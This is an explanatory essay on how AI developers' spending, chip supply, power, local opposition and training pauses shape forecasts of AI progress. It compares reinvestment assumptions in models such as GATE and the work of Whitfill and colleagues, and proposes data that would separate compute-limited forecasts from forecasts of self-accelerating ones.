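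Developers can avoid part of this delay by taking over existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they could outbid every other user, they could expand three- to fivefold without any new chips. At the fourfold yearly growth of Anthropic's compute spending, they would reach that limit in little more than a year. Their competition for existing chips would also raise chip prices.

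Political resistance can slow construction further. According to a count cited by Cunningham and colleagues, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Delays don't change the sum of the loop strengths, but they make it harder to observe. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, progress in a system above the threshold can at first look like ordinary acceleration, while a system below it can progress quickly because it has plenty of money and staff. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of models adds to the next, and how much harder further improvements become, over several generations.

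## What forecasting models assume about reinvestment

A forecast of AI progress needs a rule for future spending, because spending determines how much compute developers can use. Forecasters have chosen very different rules. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, an imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output goes into AI. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, spending speeds up once people notice how valuable AI is. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) assumes that a share of the profit from AI is reinvested in chips, power and data. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take a developer's own spending plan as given in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers what happens if compute hardly grows.

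| Model | Rule for spending | What more income from AI does |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | A planner maximises the value of all future consumption | Gives the planner more output to invest |
| Davidson's model | Spending speeds up once people notice AI's value | Helps people notice |
| *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* | A share of operating profit goes back into AI | Raises spending by that share |
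| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's projections to 2030, then steady growth | Nothing |
| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | Compute stays roughly constant | Nothing |

### How GATE works

GATE has three modules. The first turns money into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. New algorithms that halve the computation a task needs double the effective compute of every existing chip, whereas a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. The second module turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for them. The third uses these, along with human workers, machines and natural resources, to calculate the world's output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

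GATE links compute to automation using the "FLOP gap" from Davidson's model. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and the gap is how much more training compute AI needs to do every task than to start doing tasks that aren't yet automated today. If full automation takes 10<sup>36</sup> operations and the gap is a factor of 10<sup>6</sup>, AI starts to automate those tasks at 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and each tenfold increase in compute automates another sixth of them.

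Each year the planner divides the world's output:

output = consumption + new chips + hardware research + software research + other capital.

The planner chooses the division that gives people the most valuable consumption over the whole future, with later years counting somewhat less. In the basic version, the planner also has perfect foresight, so it knows how much automation each amount of compute will bring. GATE has no companies, prices or profits, and therefore no capture share or fixed reinvestment rate. The planner gives up a dollar of consumption today whenever investing it produces enough extra value later, no matter who receives that value.

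Adjustment costs stop the planner from buying everything at once. If x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the average cost of new chips, relative to their normal price, is

[(1 + ax)<sup>χ</sup> − 1] / (χax),

where a and χ determine how quickly the cost rises. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, for example, expanding the stock by 10 per cent makes new chips about 10 per cent more expensive. Doubling the stock in a year makes them 2.3 times as expensive, and quadrupling it makes them seven times as expensive. Chips also lose about 30 per cent of their value to the model each year through wear and obsolescence, so the planner must keep buying just to maintain the stock.

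### Why GATE invests so much

With default settings, GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which introduced the model, gives a figure of 20 per cent and calls the result unrealistic. It also says that investment in compute may exceed 10 per cent of world GDP, about 50 times its level at the time, before AI produces much of value.

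The investment is so large because fully automated AI could do much of the world's labour, which Potlogea and Ho estimate is paid about $50 trillion a year in total. Suppose an extra $20 trillion today brought a yearly gain of $50 trillion forward by one year. The planner would spend the money, but a developer that collected a tenth of the gain would not, because it would receive only $5 trillion, a net loss of $15 trillion.

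Epoch AI added two optional frictions to lower investment. One, the "R&D wedge", makes research look less productive to the planner, because real companies don't receive all the benefits of their research. Making research look ten times less productive barely changed investment in 2025, probably because the wedge applies only to research, while most of the early money goes to chips, factories and data centres. The wedge is therefore a poor substitute for a capture share, which would also reduce a developer's return on chips.

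The other friction is uncertainty. If the planner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks, and the R&D wedge also applies, investment falls from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output. That is still about $16 trillion, more than 20 times what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend on capital in 2026.

Frictions slow growth in the model too, but don't stop it from accelerating. Without them, the economy can grow by more than 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. With both frictions, and with displaced workers unable to move to other tasks, it grows by 12 per cent a year at 40 per cent automation. GATE's default forecast was 23 per cent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider far too aggressive.

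Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why the world invests so much less than the planner in the GATE model. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or they may doubt that robots will soon do physical work cheaply. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt the model. They accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

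Interest rates also suggest that most investors don't expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so if most investors expected such growth, rates should rise. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist, discusses why interest rates don't yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

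Epoch AI tells users that GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and are not the institute's own forecasts. The range of published forecasts is another reason for caution. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), economists and AI researchers expect AI to add between 0.1 and 30 per cent to yearly growth over a decade.

### Two reviews of GATE

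In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub recommended the GATE paper for a good economics journal. He praised its treatment of chips and software, but thought the fixed relationship it assumes between human and AI labour was a serious limitation. AI that helps an experienced lawyer today may replace or supervise her later, and a single constant can't represent that change.

Golub's comments on GATE's planner matter more for reinvestment. If markets were complete and inventors received the full benefit of their research, companies would in theory invest as the planner does. Golub suggested adding taxes and subsidies to study cases where companies don't. He also doubted that companies necessarily do too little AI research. They may do too much if each is racing for a monopoly, or if they ignore the risks their research creates for everyone else. In either case, GATE's R&D wedge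 would push investment in the wrong direction.

In *Comments from Ryan*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that GATE seems better than earlier models, including Davidson's, at showing how income from AI pays for new chip factories. His main objections are to how it treats research. He thinks it makes "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring AI that outperforms people in speed or quality. He also couldn't find any allowance for compute used for experiments, although he believed that developers used more compute for research than for training or useful inference. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario on the website was much less aggressive than his median forecast.

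GATE can overestimate investment while underestimating research progress. Research in the model responds to dollars invested, so a thousand dollars spent on human researchers has the same effect as a thousand spent on AI researchers, however good the AI researchers are. Studying the research loop from the last section requires a different model. GATE is more useful for showing which frictions reduce investment and which have little effect.

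### Noticing AI's value

Davidson's assumption that spending speeds up after people notice AI's value has held up fairly well. Alphabet's capital spending rose by 74 per cent in 2025, and its plan for 2026 implies that spending will more than double. Most firms that use AI had saved little by then, so investors and technology companies were reacting to what they expected AI to be worth. A model in which spending followed realised savings would have predicted a much smaller increase.

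Once people have noticed AI's potential, further spending depends on whether AI earns what they hoped, so a forecaster needs another rule to say how long the rapid growth in spending will last.

Forecasting models could use revenue as an anchor. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew roughly tenfold for every 15 ECI points between 2023 and 2025. If that pattern continued from the $81 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in October 2026, its revenue would reach $810 billion a year after 15 more points and $8.1 trillion after 30, which is about a quarter of American GDP.

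A rule that produces such numbers so quickly can't hold for long, and this one already seems to be weakening. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4.7-fold a year. At 14 ECI points a year, that is roughly a fivefold increase per 15 points instead of a tenfold one. Forecasters who use the tenfold rule to infer capability from revenue would also go wrong, because it implies 15 more ECI points for another tenfold rise in revenue, while the fivefold rule implies more than 21.

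A more direct rule is to reinvest a share of profit, as in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. Leaving out running costs, the yearly change in the capital available for AI is

rK<sup>ζ</sup> − δK,

where K is capital, r the intensity of reinvestment, δ depreciation and ζ the returns to scale. Take r = 0.6, δ = 0.3 and a starting capital of 1. If ζ is 1, capital grows by 30 per cent a year for ever. If ζ is 0.5, growth stops when capital reaches 4. Doubling r raises that ceiling to 16, but growth still stops. Only when ζ is above 1 can growth speed up as capital accumulates.

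In this model, companies can't reinvest more than 100% of their profit. In the third quarter of 2026, however, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more on capital than their operations brought in. Money from lenders and shareholders has to be counted separately, and that funding may stop for reasons that have little to do with this year's profit.

Reinvestment may also be too slow to matter once AI does most of the research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) summarises the milestones that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses to divide AI progress. The group estimates that, at full speed, getting from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 1.5 years. Anthropic has ordered much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. In a transition that fast, a developer would mostly use chips it had ordered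 beforehand, and its new revenue could buy few more in time.

### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker forecast AI's time horizon, a measure from METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that better algorithms come from compute for experiments. Using the same λ and β as before, their long-run result is

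growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 per cent. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too, because training runs and algorithms both improve more slowly.

The formula requires γ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation in horizons within each combination of model family and benchmark, though the slope flattened somewhat for the largest models. Allowing for how well each model's size matched the amount of its training data raised the share explained to 95 per cent, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

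The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of future spending, which were published in a news report. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The forecast is that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80 per cent reliability on the same tasks, the delay is seven years.

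A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. For example, the horizon might double every 7 months until the end of 2028 and every 14 months after that. A milestone still four doublings away at the end of 2028 would then arrive 28 months late, and one eight doublings away would arrive 56 months late.

The dates already look too late. Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) then reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Even if horizons now double only every four months, AI would reach a horizon of one month of work, about 167 hours, in 2027, before compute growth is due to slow. The proportional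 relationship could still be right, in which case a slowdown would delay later milestones instead.

A more basic objection is that the model leaves out research labour. This rules out a software-only acceleration by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects a milder slowdown, because developers would put more money into algorithms when compute becomes scarce. METR also expects AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which may be happening now.

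Whitfill and colleagues show in an appendix how much research labour, human or artificial, could offset slower growth in compute. Their example sets λ/β to 1 and counts labour as half of the research input. If compute growth halves but labour keeps growing at its old rate, growth in the time horizon falls by 37.5 per cent instead of 50.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that AI does all the research. Progress can then accelerate on a fixed number of chips if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by about 15 per cent. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, each doubling lowers it by about 13 per cent. Spending doesn't determine which case applies, although more chips would make progress faster in both.

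### When investment becomes large relative to GDP

AI spending can't outgrow the economy for ever, and the next table shows how soon the limit would matter. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026. The table assumes that American GDP is $32 trillion that year and grows by 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. The companies' spending doubles every year in one case and grows by 38 per cent a year in the other, which matches Fitzgerald's estimate of $1 trillion for 2027.

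| Year | Spending if it doubles yearly | Share of US GDP | Spending if it grows by 38% | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.5 trillion | 4% | $1.0 trillion | 3% |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | 8% | $1.4 trillion | 4% |
| 2029 | $5.8 trillion | 16% | $1.9 trillion | 5% |
| 2030 | $11.6 trillion | 30% | $2.6 trillion | 7% |
| 2031 | $23.2 trillion | 57% | $3.6 trillion | 9% |
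| 2032 | $46.4 trillion | 108% | $5.0 trillion | 12% |

Spending that doubles yearly passes 10 per cent of GDP in 2029 and exceeds the whole of GDP in 2032. Faster economic growth would make little difference at first, since spending would still pass 10 per cent in 2029 if GDP grew by 20 per cent a year, as in some of GATE's simulations. These shares are somewhat too high, because the companies build some of their data centres abroad and not all the money is for AI. Halving them would delay each threshold by only about a year.

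Ten per cent isn't a natural limit. In July 2025, the investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), estimated that spending on AI data centres as a share of GDP was around 20 per cent of the railways' peak. If spending in 2026 is 84 per cent higher than in 2025, as it was in the third quarter, AI would pass the railway peak in 2028 on the doubling path and in about 2030 on the slower one. Kedrosky also notes that railways last for generations, while data centres need new chips every few years. A country that wanted to keep its AI investment at railway levels would have to keep paying for replacements.

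Several other forecasts rely on the same arithmetic. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* extrapolates the growth in training costs from 2016 to 2023 and gets $60 billion for a single model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, which it finds implausible. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* expects funding to keep up its current pace only until about 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) agrees that exponential growth in inputs soon becomes impossible, but saw no sign of a slowdown in late 2025. The spending plans for 2026 and 2027 don't show one either.

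Storm (2025) goes further in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, arguing that the strategy must fail. He lists the $5 trillion of data-centre investment planned between 2026 and 2030 as one of the strategy's bottlenecks. Spread evenly, that is $1 trillion a year, or about 3 per cent of GDP. An economy can afford this if the data centres earn enough, so the amount alone doesn't prove that the investment will fail.

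How compute grows after investment reaches the limit matters more than the limit's exact level. If investment stops rising as a share of GDP, it can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows by 5 per cent a year and each dollar buys 35 per cent more computing power than a year earlier, compute would grow by about 42 per cent a year. At OpenAI, time horizons and compute have grown at nearly the same rate, so under the proportional rule the horizon would double about every two years.

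A plateau would also remove a temporary boost to the economy. An increase in investment from $725 billion to $1.45 trillion adds to GDP growth in the year it happens, but staying at $1.45 trillion adds nothing further to growth. George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank made this point in a note that TechSpot reported. He wrote that AI investment would have to stay "parabolic" to keep contributing to growth, which he thought highly unlikely.

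### Limits that money removes slowly

Money can't shorten every step of building a data centre. GATE includes a limit on the heat that computers can release, but it is far too high to matter this decade. The limit is 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations a year. Reaching it with Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $200 quintillion, or some two million years of world output. A shortage of power stations and grid connections will stop developers long before then.

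*Power Couple?* (2026) models this nearer constraint by linking AI growth to investment in power systems, with separate calibrations for the United States, China and the European Union. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* also includes power, and assumes its price rises as AI companies buy more. An extra dollar of revenue therefore adds less compute where electricity is scarce, even if the developer reinvests the whole dollar.

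Chips also have long lead times. *GATE* cites an estimate that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and its suppliers can't expand quickly either. Memory chip makers need such factories too, so a developer with plenty of cash can still lack enough memory for the processors it has bought. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. These delays would move the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

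Local opposition has already led developers to cancel data-centre projects. Developers can offer a town more tax revenue or build elsewhere, but a new site has to go through planning again and may need its own grid connection.

Developers can also choose to pause training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which lasted until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI paused more training of its most capable models in late September after another incident, according to the Associated Press. Customers kept paying during these pauses, but for a time more revenue could not lead to more frontier training. The companies could still save the money or spend it on safety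 research.

| Limit | Models that include it |
|---|---|
| Power | *Power Couple?* and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*; GATE has only the distant heat limit |
| Chip supply | GATE, through adjustment costs, without separating memory from processors |
| Local opposition and regulation | None of these models directly |
| Pauses by developers | *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* studies deliberate pacing; GATE users can cap the size of training runs |

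Whitfill and colleagues offer a website that converts any path of compute into a path of time horizons. Users can enter the effect of any of these limits by hand, for example by keeping compute flat for six months, but it is hard to know how large the effect will be.

### What would separate the forecasts

While compute grows three- to fourfold a year, both kinds of forecast predict rapid progress, so rapid progress is weak evidence for either. Their predictions differ when compute growth slows. Suppose the growth rate of log compute halves for two years. If progress is proportional to growth in log compute, the best models should gain about 7 ECI points a year instead of 14. If AI research can accelerate on existing chips, they should gain at least 14 a year, and more in the second year than in the first. This difference is much larger than the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's current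 estimates of the trend.

The pauses of 2026 were too short for this test, and in August OpenAI's researchers used most of the freed chips for other models. OpenAI's projections suggest a longer slowdown might begin around 2028.

A test would also need better data on research spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that developers report what share of this spending goes to compute, and calls this highly feasible because they already track the costs. The share should rise as AI takes over work from staff. It would also rise if a developer bought more chips for experiments, so this measure too needs a breakdown of compute by use. If progress did not slow while compute growth slowed and AI researchers used a growing share of the compute, that would be strong evidence for acceleration.

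Comparing developers might give an earlier answer. Anthropic's compute spending has grown faster than OpenAI's. If compute limits progress, Anthropic's models should therefore improve faster over several years, unless OpenAI gets more from each chip. But developers learn from each other's published methods and hire each other's staff, which would hide part of any difference.
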